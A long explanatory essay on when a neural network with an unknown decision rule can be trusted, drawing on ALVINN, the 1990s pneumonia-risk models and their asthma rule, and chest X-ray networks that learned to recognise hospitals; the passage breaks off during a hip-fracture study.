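# Trusting a neural network whose decision rule is unknown

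## Decision rules, hidden features and why test scores do not reveal them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers give it examples with the right answers, and a training procedure changes the weights until the network's answers mostly match. Nobody writes down how the program should get from an input to an answer. Training produces a decision rule, which maps features of the input to a prediction. A feature is any property of the input that carries information the network can use. Often neither the developers nor the users can say which features a given rule relies on. They know how often the network was right on the examples they tried, and they have to judge from that how far to trust it on other inputs.

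Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, met this problem in 1991 in a Humvee driven by ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a network he had built to steer from camera images. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), reports that after two miles of training on a four-lane divided highway, the network drove by itself for about four miles. At a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge, the vehicle then swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) places the drive on city streets, but the thesis was written soon after the event and is probably more reliable.

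ALVINN was a tiny network with 3,960 weighted connections. Its input was a camera image reduced to a grid of 30 by 32 brightness values. These fed four intermediate units, which fed 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau drew the weights as pictures and saw that many of the largest ones led from the upper corners of the image. Throughout training, the upper left corner had contained grass from the median strip, which appeared as a dark triangle. The triangle grew as the vehicle drifted left, so its size was a good indication of how hard to turn right. The network had learned to steer by the grass and largely ignored the centre and bottom of the image. It therefore had trouble on the bridge, where there was no grass. Guardrails caused the same trouble. On 32 test images that contained one, the average steering error was more than double the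 average over the full set of 180.

### How a network comes by its rule

During training, Pomerleau drove, and each camera image was paired with the direction he was steering at that moment. The network computed a steering direction from the image. An algorithm called back-propagation then compared the two directions, calculated how much each weight had contributed to the difference, and adjusted each weight slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the network's steering was close to his.

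This procedure does not specify lanes or grass as features, so the network can learn to use any feature that lowers the error. Pomerleau intended this, and he processed the images as little as he could so that training would determine which features mattered. The approach also let him train networks for dirt roads, for night driving with a laser sensor and for driving alongside a railway line without writing a new program for each.

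The grass was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not connected to it in the way the task requires. Until Pomerleau drew his diagrams, it was also a hidden feature, one that the network uses without its developers or users knowing. A hidden feature need not be a shortcut. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, gave Scientific American the example of a network that learns from old mammograms which women went on to develop breast cancer. It might pick up a valid marker in the tissue that medicine has not yet discovered.

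Some hidden features are hard to find because an auditor would not think to test for them or because people cannot perceive them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be using subtle differences of colour, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision. The best-known animal case is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements of the questioner. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

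Machine learning researchers call the link between such a feature and the right answer a spurious correlation. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists backgrounds, textures and secondary objects in images as typical examples, and calls these links spurious because they tend to change when the data change.

Pomerleau had a good reason to doubt that more training data would solve the problem. Over many miles of highway, the grass does indicate how to steer, and bridges are rare. Training minimises total error, and following the grass reduces error slightly on almost every image while increasing it greatly on only a few, so the total is lower. Geirhos and colleagues similarly observe that data sets many times larger still contain plenty of shortcuts.

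Adding random noise to the training images, another standard remedy, made ALVINN worse because the noise hid the thin lane markings but not the large patch of grass. Pomerleau fixed the problem by making the corners of the images an unreliable guide. Three out of every four times he presented an image, he recoloured an existing patch or inserted a new one, usually towards an upper corner. The retrained network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles, a record for autonomous driving at the time. That run ended when the width of the road changed, which the network could not handle either.

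### Two rules with one score

Developers usually test a network on held-out data, which they set aside before training, often at random. This test catches a network that has only memorised its training examples, but it misses a shortcut, because the held-out data come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcut. The shortcut can fail when the data the network meets in use differ from its training data. This change is called a distribution shift, and ALVINN met one at the bridge.

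An invented example shows how a test can fail to reveal which rule a network has learned. Suppose a network reads chest X-rays and answers "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It may have learned to "follow the lung shadow", answering "pneumonia" when a certain shadow appears on the lung, or to "follow the hospital tag", answering "pneumonia" when the film shows a small metal tag. At the hospital that supplied the data, only the ward that treats pneumonia uses the tags, and the tag appears on the same films as the shadow. On a held-out test of 1,000 images, the two rules give the same answer every time. Both are right on 950 images and wrong on the same 50, because the shadow is a good but imperfect sign of pneumonia.

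Those 1,000 agreements are evidence that the rules rarely disagree on this hospital's images. Let *p* be the fraction of all images at the hospital on which they disagree. The chance of finding no disagreement in 1,000 randomly drawn images is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls below 5% once *p* passes about 0.003. So we can be 95% confident that the rules disagree on at most about 0.3% of the hospital's images. This is called the rule of three. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*.

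If the network is then used at a second hospital, where half the films carry a tag for reasons unrelated to the shadow or the disease, the shadow still indicates disease as it did before, but the tag no longer does.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of "follow the lung shadow" | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy of "follow the hospital tag" | 95% | 50% |
| Images on which the rules disagree | at most about 0.3% | 50% |

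A larger test at the first hospital would not have given any warning. A million images without a disagreement would lower the limit to three in a million, but the tag rule would still score 50% at the second hospital, because the limit applies only to the population the images came from. The 50% score also depends on how the second hospital tags its films. If it tagged every film and one patient in ten had pneumonia, the tag rule would always answer "pneumonia" and be right 10% of the time.

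A few images showing the shadow without the tag, and a few showing the tag without the shadow, would distinguish the rules. This is a stress test, an evaluation built to show whether a network depends on a particular feature or fails under a particular change. Somebody has to suspect the tag before they can design such a test. Developers of actual X-ray networks have had to learn which features to suspect from failures at new hospitals.

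### Three ways a rule can go unidentified

Identifying a network's decision rule means establishing which features the rule uses and how, well enough to predict what the network will do on new inputs. People who say they do not know a network's rule may mean different things, and what would help depends on which is true.

More than one decision rule can fit the same training data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also work on held-out images from the same source, so test scores cannot show which one the network learned. A person would go by shape, but the network had learned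 position, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers moved the objects to new places. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the right choice, so the network had made no mistake by the standard it was trained on. A network's design can also affect which rule it learns. A convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have used position here. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general condition its current name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The term means that one training procedure can return many networks with equal test scores but different rules.

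A rule may also be fixed but unreadable. Once training stops, the weights determine the answer to every possible input, and anyone with a copy can compute it. But the weights don't come with a description of the rule in terms of features, and information about a feature such as "grass" lies in the combined effect of many connections. Pomerleau's network had four intermediate units, and he could mostly work out its rule by examining the weights and feeding the network images of the road in systematically varied positions. But one unit that plainly detected the left edge of the road also had large weights from a column of pixels at the far right, which he called puzzling and did not explain. This kind of inspection is much harder for networks now in use, which have billions of weights.

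Several incompatible descriptions may fit the same network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three units to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They searched it exhaustively for explanations and found 85 different sub-networks that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For each sub-network, there were on average about 536 consistent ways to read its units as logic gates. All of these explanations count as correct by the usual criteria.

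How much this matters depends on what the account is for. As Méloux and colleagues point out, someone who only wants to predict or control the network can accept any account that lets them do so. That seems right for XOR, which has four possible inputs, all of which every account gets right. The argument seems weaker for a network whose inputs nobody can list, since two accounts that agree on every image an auditor has tried could still disagree on the next one.

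Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a more hopeful position in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a network is a well-defined question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to extract these explanations by tracing causes inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field's success depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If they are right, better tools can solve the problem of unreadable weights. Underspecification would remain, because reading one network's rule settles the matter only for that network, and a second training run on the same data could still produce a different rule.

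### Accuracy, predictability and trust

Average accuracy is the share of right answers over some population of inputs. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a model will do, and where it will fail, under conditions they have not yet tested. A model can have either one without the other. A network that follows the tag scores 95% at the first hospital, but a developer who does not know about the tag cannot predict what it will do at the second. A developer who does know can name the films the network will get wrong at the second hospital before anyone runs it there, even though its accuracy there is still 50%.

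Trust is an attitude, and people can hold it for bad reasons. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treat a user's trust in a model as trust that some contract, stated or unstated, will hold, and they separate warranted from unwarranted trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a doctor relies on the lung-shadow network because its brochure is attractive, that trust is unwarranted. The doctor trusts the network the right amount only by luck, and would have trusted the tag network just as much on the strength of the same brochure.

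Jacovi and Miller argue that warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its observed behaviour. So a person can be justified in trusting a network without having identified its rule. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, made a similar point to Scientific American by comparing networks to the human brain, which everyone trusts without understanding how it works. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants every network explained before use. But a record of good behaviour supports trust only under conditions like those in which the record was made. Pomerleau's network drove well for four miles of highway, which was poor evidence of how it would handle a bridge. In his thesis, Pomerleau took a middle view. He thought an unexplained network could still be useful, but he wanted to understand his own because that could show him where it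 was likely to fail, and a single failure in driving can be catastrophic.

In the X-ray case, whether the held-out test justifies trust depends on the contract. The test supports trust in either network if the hospital has bought "95% accuracy on our films, taken as we take them now". But if the hospital believes it has bought a pneumonia detector, it cannot tell from the test whether it has one.

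## A pneumonia-risk network that was set aside because its rules could not be read

In the mid-1990s, a team of doctors and computer scientists based mainly in Pittsburgh had to decide whether a neural network's good test scores justified using it to help choose which pneumonia patients to send home. Hospital care for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, and patients with mild cases were usually more comfortable at home. But about one in nine admitted patients died. The team wanted a model to identify patients who would do well at home on antibiotics. A neural network was the most accurate of the several kinds of model they trained, but they decided not to use it.

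### The patients and the models

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults in 78 American hospitals. For each patient, they had 46 findings from the start of the hospital stay, including age, breathing rate, blood tests, X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma. They also knew whether the patient had died in hospital. They trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One model was a neural network with eight intermediate units and about 600 weights, while another had only ten adjustable numbers.

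Cooper and colleagues' main measure was the share of patients who died among those a model predicted would survive. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. Across the whole range the team examined, the models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. The team calculated that showing a real difference between logistic regression, the standard statistical method, and any of the other models would take at least 27,000 patients, and over two million for some pairs.

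The network also did better than logistic regression on a second set of records. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom had stayed at home. The models had to predict a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, admission to intensive care for certain emergencies, or a severe complication. The score was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774.

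That gap overstates how much better the network was than models a person could read. Logistic regression scored 0.829 but was trained on half as many patients, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that their way of choosing its variables had lowered its score. A set of 35 written rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network's score.

### The asthma rule

The rules came from a program that Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues describe in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). It searched the records for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and has enough oxygen in the blood, predict low risk". Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project's networks, reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the program learned the rule that a history of asthma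 lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for people with pneumonia, so the team asked the doctors on the project about the rule. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them aggressively. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, add that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, and that this care brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

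This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the doctors' judgement and on Caruana's later accounts. The team's papers from 1995, 1997 and 2005 list asthma among the variables but do not mention the rule. The asthma rule probably came from the inpatient records, because none of the 35 rules from the second set uses asthma. If so, the rule and the network's large lead over logistic regression come from different datasets. Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead on the inpatient records at about 0.02.

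The rule was accurate about the records and dangerous as a guide to action because these involve two different probabilities. For patients with findings *x*, a model trained on the records learns

P(death | *x*) = Σ P(*t* | *x*) × P(death | *x*, *t*),

where the sum runs over the treatments *t* and P(*t* | *x*) is how often doctors gave each treatment to such patients. To decide whether to send someone home, a doctor needs the chance that this patient would die at home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every asthma patient receives intensive care and 6% of them die, but 20% would die at home. The sum then contains only the intensive-care term. A perfect model answers 6%, well below the average of 11%, and the patient looks like a good candidate for home care. A held-out test confirms the 6% however large it is, because doctors gave the patients in the test intensive care too.

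Asthma was therefore a shortcut that predicted survival in the records only because of the treatment the model was supposed to help ration.

Cooper and colleagues knew in 1997 that inpatient records could not show which patients would be safe at home, so they explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. If the doctors were right, asthma patients were a counterexample to this assumption.

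Adding patients treated at home reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the 2005 test, the network recommended home care for 394 patients, of whom 5 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, of whom 5 (1.8%) had a dire outcome. These figures make the network look at least as safe as the doctors, but doctors had admitted 132 of the network's 394 patients, and nobody knows how those 132 would have done at home. The published figures imply that three of the five dire outcomes in the network's group occurred among them, despite hospital care. That is too few to show that the network was wrong about these patients, but a third of its recommendations depended on the assumption.

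### Why the team did not repair the network

Caruana and colleagues list three ways the team could have fixed the asthma problem: retrain the network without asthma patients, remove asthma from its inputs, or relabel the asthma patients as if they had died. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but it could be repaired in one step because it had a single weight for asthma. Someone could change that weight from negative to positive or set it to zero.

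The team worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially good care, and the network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The team had found one bad pattern using the rule program, but the network was more accurate than the rules, so it had probably learned things that were not in them. The team chose to go forward only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression.

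Nobody reports having checked that the network had learned the asthma pattern. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues wrote that it certainly had, since a simpler program had found it, and in 2017 Caruana was "pretty sure". This inference is reasonable, and they could have tested it easily. Asthma was a single named input, so they could have switched it on and off in each test patient's record and watched whether the predicted risk went down or up. The same test would have worked for any other input they thought to try, and the inpatient records had only 46 findings. A pattern that appeared only in certain combinations, such as asthma in young patients with a normal temperature, would have been harder to find.

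### A readable model trained on the same records

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 inpatients with a generalised additive model. A model of this kind works out a separate score for each feature and adds the scores together:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *p* is the predicted chance of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each *f*ᵢ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line, but in this model training can give it almost any shape. The last sum covers pairs of features whose effects depend on each other. The researchers included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs and drew each as a coloured map.

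Anyone can trace a prediction through such a model. A death rate of about 10% corresponds to a total score of −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point, which raises the total to −1.2 and the predicted chance of death to about 23%.

The asthma term was negative, so asthma lowered the predicted risk, as it had in the rule program. A doctor could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Deleting it barely changes the average prediction, because the researchers centre every curve on zero. Caruana warns against removing asthma from the data before training, because other features, such as wheezing, could then take over part of its role and the pattern would remain in the model but be harder to notice.

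The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as being at lower risk than other patients. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern, which bears out their fear that asthma was not the only problem. Caruana's team did not confirm the cause and proposed to edit the model's terms for these conditions only if further investigation supported their suspicion.

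Using a readable model barely reduced accuracy on these records, as measured by AUC. The network's AUC for the inpatients is an estimate based on its reported lead over logistic regression.

| Model | Inpatients (death in hospital) | Inpatients and outpatients (dire outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Written rules | not given | 0.851 |
| Neural network | about 0.86 | 0.863 |
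| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | not tested |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 | not tested |

On a much larger task, predicting which of 100,823 patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model with pairs scored 0.7833, and the best of the less readable methods scored 0.7835.

Repairing the model by deleting its asthma term should make it safer to use but slightly worse on a held-out test, because patients with asthma did survive more often in the records. Caruana and colleagues don't report a score for the repaired model, but a lower score would not have been a reason to reject it.

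Reading a model can also miss faults. The asthma term stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed, and a harmful term that agreed with their beliefs would probably go unnoticed. The curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. The researchers could suggest reasons, such as retirement or doctors treating the very old differently, but could not tell whether the jumps were real. The readmission model had over 4,000 terms, too many to examine carefully, so the researchers showed the six most important for each of three patients.

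### The case against using a rule nobody has read

Caruana (2017) gave a strong version of the lesson in slides for a talk on transparent machine learning. He asked whether a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would be safe to use. He answered no, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it. The argument is that a rule nobody has read may contain harmful parts that tests on past data cannot reveal, so a model with such a rule should not decide anything important.

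The findings on chest pain and lung disease make it especially hard to deny that an unread rule may contain harmful parts. But this claim is weak, because it applies equally to a doctor's intuition, which nobody can read either, and because we can't infer from it how common the harmful parts are or how many patients they would affect.

The claim about past data holds for a held-out test, as the 6% example shows. It also holds for a more demanding test that hospitals now use, which Anna Goldenberg, a scientist at SickKids Research Institute in Toronto, described in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019). The hospital runs the model on live patients without showing clinicians its output, then compares its predictions with what happens. This test would have missed the pneumonia network's fault with asthma, because doctors would have kept sending asthma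 patients to intensive care. But the claim does not hold for every test on past data, since a stress test that switched asthma on and off in old records could have exposed the fault.

Even if both claims are true, the conclusion also requires showing that no other safeguard would catch the harm. Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997 that doctors treat a prediction as one factor among several, and a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous might overrule the network. How much protection this gives depends on how clinicians respond to a model's advice, which experiments have since measured.

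One would also have to show that leaving the network out does less harm than using it. In the 2005 test, doctors had sent home 18 patients whom the network would have admitted, and 3 of them had a dire outcome, more than nine times the rate among everyone treated at home. So few patients provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that refusing to use the network could also have harmed some patients. The team had readable models that were nearly as accurate, so they could avoid the risk of an unread rule with little loss of accuracy. The argument for setting a network aside is much weaker where no such model exists.

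### Whether accuracy alone can justify trust

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read from the start. She objects to the common practice of explaining an opaque model afterwards. An explanation that matched the model on every input would amount to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She also argues that readable models are usually about as accurate when the inputs are meaningful variables, as they were in the pneumonia records. Caruana told NCMJ, a North Carolina medical journal, that some clinicians he knows say they will never again use a model they cannot interpret.

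Rudin's case is harder to make for images, where a single pixel means little and there is no "asthma" input to plot. As a compromise, some researchers build networks with parts that people can interpret, such as one that reads mammograms by comparing a new case with earlier ones, as radiologists do. Such a network is easier to check than an ordinary one, but people still can't interpret much of it.

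Others think a good enough track record can justify trust by itself. Eric Topol, director of the Scripps Research Translational Institute, told Undark that hospitals should use these models if trials on new patients validate them, even when doctors have no idea why they work.

The history of drugs supports this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also been badly wrong about treatments they thought they understood. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease returning, and clinical trials later showed that they were wrong. If doctors rejected accurate models in favour of less accurate ones they could explain, some patients would be harmed for the sake of an explanation that might be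 false.

Defenders of accuracy can also say that the asthma case is not evidence against their view. The network's predictions were correct for patients who received the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use those predictions for a different purpose. Caruana agrees that whether a model is correct depends on its use. An insurer setting aside money for future claims would want the model to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because their risk is lower when they receive the usual care.

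This is a good reply, but it makes accuracy a weaker reason for trust than it seemed. Aspirin is judged by what happened to people who took it, while the network was judged by what happened to patients whom doctors had treated without its advice. The comparison with drugs therefore supports trusting a network that has passed a trial in use, but not one that has only scored well on old records.

Juan Durán, a philosopher, and Karin Jongsma, a bioethicist, argued in 2021 that people can be justified in believing a medical model's output if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can see inside the model. Evidence of reliability includes validation, checks that results hold up when conditions vary, a history of successful use, and expert judgement.

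The pneumonia network performed well on held-out patients, doctors had selected its inputs, and its error rates varied little when the team retrained it on ten other random splits of the data. None of this evidence revealed the asthma fault. Experts recognised the fault only because another program had produced a rule that they could read.

Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability alone does not justify a doctor in acting on the output. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the account to how people specify, use and maintain an algorithm, as well as how they build it. This partly answers the objection, because a reliable process for using the network would have included asking whether records of hospital care were enough to answer a question about home care. It is still unclear how anyone would know they had asked enough such questions.

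The philosopher of science Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the debate puts too much weight on whether people can see inside a model. She thinks the evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent matters more, and she calls a shortage of such evidence "link uncertainty". Her subject is scientific understanding, but the idea fits this case well. Good evidence linked the network to deaths under usual care, but very little linked it to deaths at home. The additive model came from the same records and had the same weakness. Reading it added no data about patients at home, but it let doctors compare each term with what they knew from elsewhere, and their knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma supplied some of the missing evidence.

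### What a clinical trial can supply

A clinical trial can supply this evidence without anyone reading the rule. Cooper and colleagues noted in 1997 that sending severely ill patients home at random would be unethical, so they proposed randomising which clinicians received the model's advice. The model would have proved useful if the patients of clinicians with the advice did at least as well as the other patients, and more of them stayed at home.

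Readable models have gone through this kind of test. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, used the same 14,199 inpatients to derive a rule that sorts patients into five classes. The 2005 paper by Cooper and colleagues cites a controlled trial of 1,743 patients in which clinicians saw a model's mortality predictions. Hospitals used fewer resources and patients did no worse. The same kind of trial could test a network whose rules cannot be read, and passing it would have justified the same trust.

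But a trial mainly measures an average, so it can miss a fault like the asthma rule. Suppose a trial of the same size assigns about 870 patients to doctors who always follow a faulty network, and 5% of them, about 44, have asthma. With the invented death rates used earlier, about 9 of the 44 would die at home, compared with about 3 under usual care. If 11% of all patients die, each half of the trial would have around 96 deaths, and chance alone would make the halves differ by 13 or more about a third of the time, so nobody would notice six extra deaths in the total. If the network helped other patients, the total might even fall.

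The researchers could compare the asthma patients separately, but only if they knew asthma was worth checking. For a smaller group, even the right comparison might be inconclusive. If the trial included 30 pregnant women who followed the network's advice and none of them died, their death rate could still be as high as about 10% by the rule of three. Someone reading the model can spot a suspicious term that affects very few patients, while a trial can show whether using the model does more good than harm overall.

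A trial's result also depends on how the hospitals in it work. In the inpatient records, a zero for a blood test meant either that the result was normal or that nobody had recorded one. The additive model gave a lower risk to patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital began to order it for everyone, this clue would disappear even though the patients' health had not changed. A network whose rules cannot be read could depend on many such habits, and nobody would know which changes in practice required a new trial.

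Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard Medical School, told Undark that people should worry more about how often these programs are wrong over time than about whether anyone can see inside them. Continued monitoring would catch some failures that a trial missed, including a rise in deaths among patients sent home on a network's recommendation. It would be less good at catching unnecessary admissions, because when a patient recovers in hospital, the record does not show whether that patient would have recovered just as well at home.

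## Medical image models that recognise the hospital as well as the disease

The pneumonia network of the 1990s had 46 named inputs, so a doctor could at least check how it used asthma. An X-ray network may receive 50,000 unnamed pixels. The pixels show the patient's lungs, but they also carry traces of the scanner, the technician's habits and the software that stored the picture. If one hospital has sicker patients than another, these traces predict disease, and a network can learn to use them without anyone noticing.

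### How knowing the hospital raises a pneumonia score

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They rebuilt CheXNet, a published network for reading chest X-rays, and trained it on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, keeping the Indiana X-rays only for testing. They measured performance by AUC.

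| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on films from both hospitals scored 0.733 on NIH films and 0.805 on Mount Sinai films. Its score of 0.931 on the two sets mixed together looks odd because it is much higher than either.

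Of the Mount Sinai films, 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH films, so a rule could ignore the lungs and predict pneumonia from the hospital alone, giving every Mount Sinai film a high risk and every NIH film a low one. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 films with pneumonia (91.5%), and NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 films without it (79.9%). The rule's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen film with pneumonia above a randomly chosen film without it.

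- The chance that the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH is 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731. The rule ranks these pairs correctly.
- The chance of the reverse is 0.085 × 0.201 = 0.017. The rule ranks these pairs wrongly.
- In the remaining 0.252 of cases both films come from the same hospital. The rule gives them equal scores, which counts as half right.

The AUC is therefore 0.731 + 0.252/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this rule on their test films and got 0.861. So a rule that uses no information about the lungs beats every score the networks achieved within a single hospital, although the rule does no better than chance there.

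By the same arithmetic, the trained network could have reached 0.931 overall, with its modest scores inside each hospital, only by ranking at least 97% of pairs correctly when the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH. Some of that accuracy may reflect real differences in illness, since most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. But the films also contained enough information to identify the hospital. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, it was right for more than 99.9% of the films from NIH and Mount Sinai.

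A network that recognises the hospital can rank patients wrongly when it is used elsewhere. The odds of pneumonia (the chance that a patient has it divided by the chance that they don't) were about 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, a ratio of 43. Minimising training error therefore favours raising the odds about 43-fold when a film looks as if it came from Mount Sinai rather than NIH. Suppose a new hospital has two scanners, one producing pictures like Mount Sinai's and the other like NIH's, and staff send patients to whichever is free. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a shadow on the lung raises the odds tenfold and clear lungs halve them. The network would give a patient with a shadow, filmed on the NIH-like scanner, odds of 0.12, or a risk of 11%. It would rank a patient with clear lungs, filmed on the other scanner, as more likely to have pneumonia, with odds of 0.26, or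 a risk of 21%.

If every film at the new hospital looked like Mount Sinai's, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but all the predicted risks would be much too high. An outside test that reports only an AUC would not reveal this error. Zech and colleagues also plotted predicted risks against observed rates, where a well-calibrated model has a slope of 1. Their slopes ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at NIH to 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai.

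The best evidence that the networks exploited the difference between hospitals is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each set. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The second column below shows the score for a rule that used only the hospital, calculated as above.

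| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the worst held-out score did best in Indiana, and anyone choosing among the five by held-out score, the usual test, would have picked the one that did worst there.

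The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 films there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730. In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than the networks trained on one, so pooling the data may well have helped. But its score of 0.931 on films from those two hospitals was a poor predictor of its score in Indiana, which was 0.815.

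An attribution map, which scores each part of an image by how much it mattered, highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark left or right. The token is a real counterpart of the hospital tag in the earlier invented example. Covering it would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

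Training a network only on one hospital's X-rays would also be unsafe. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell the emergency department's portable X-rays from those of the inpatient wards without a mistake in more than 6,000 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues learned afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

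Even the pneumonia rates partly reflected how the films were labelled. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai films counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used. A network that learned to recognise Mount Sinai therefore learned something about how its reports were labelled as well as how ill its patients were.

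### A fracture network tested on matched patients

Several of the same researchers then asked how much a network's score within one hospital system depended on such features. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 Mount Sinai patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. Their network scored an AUC of 0.78 on held-out X-rays.

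The researchers changed the test set so that the suspected clues no longer worked, rather than trying the network at another hospital. For each of the 207 fracture films in the test set, they looked for a film without a fracture that was otherwise as similar as possible. If the two groups contain the same mix of scanners, for example, recognising the scanner does not help a network predict who has a fracture.

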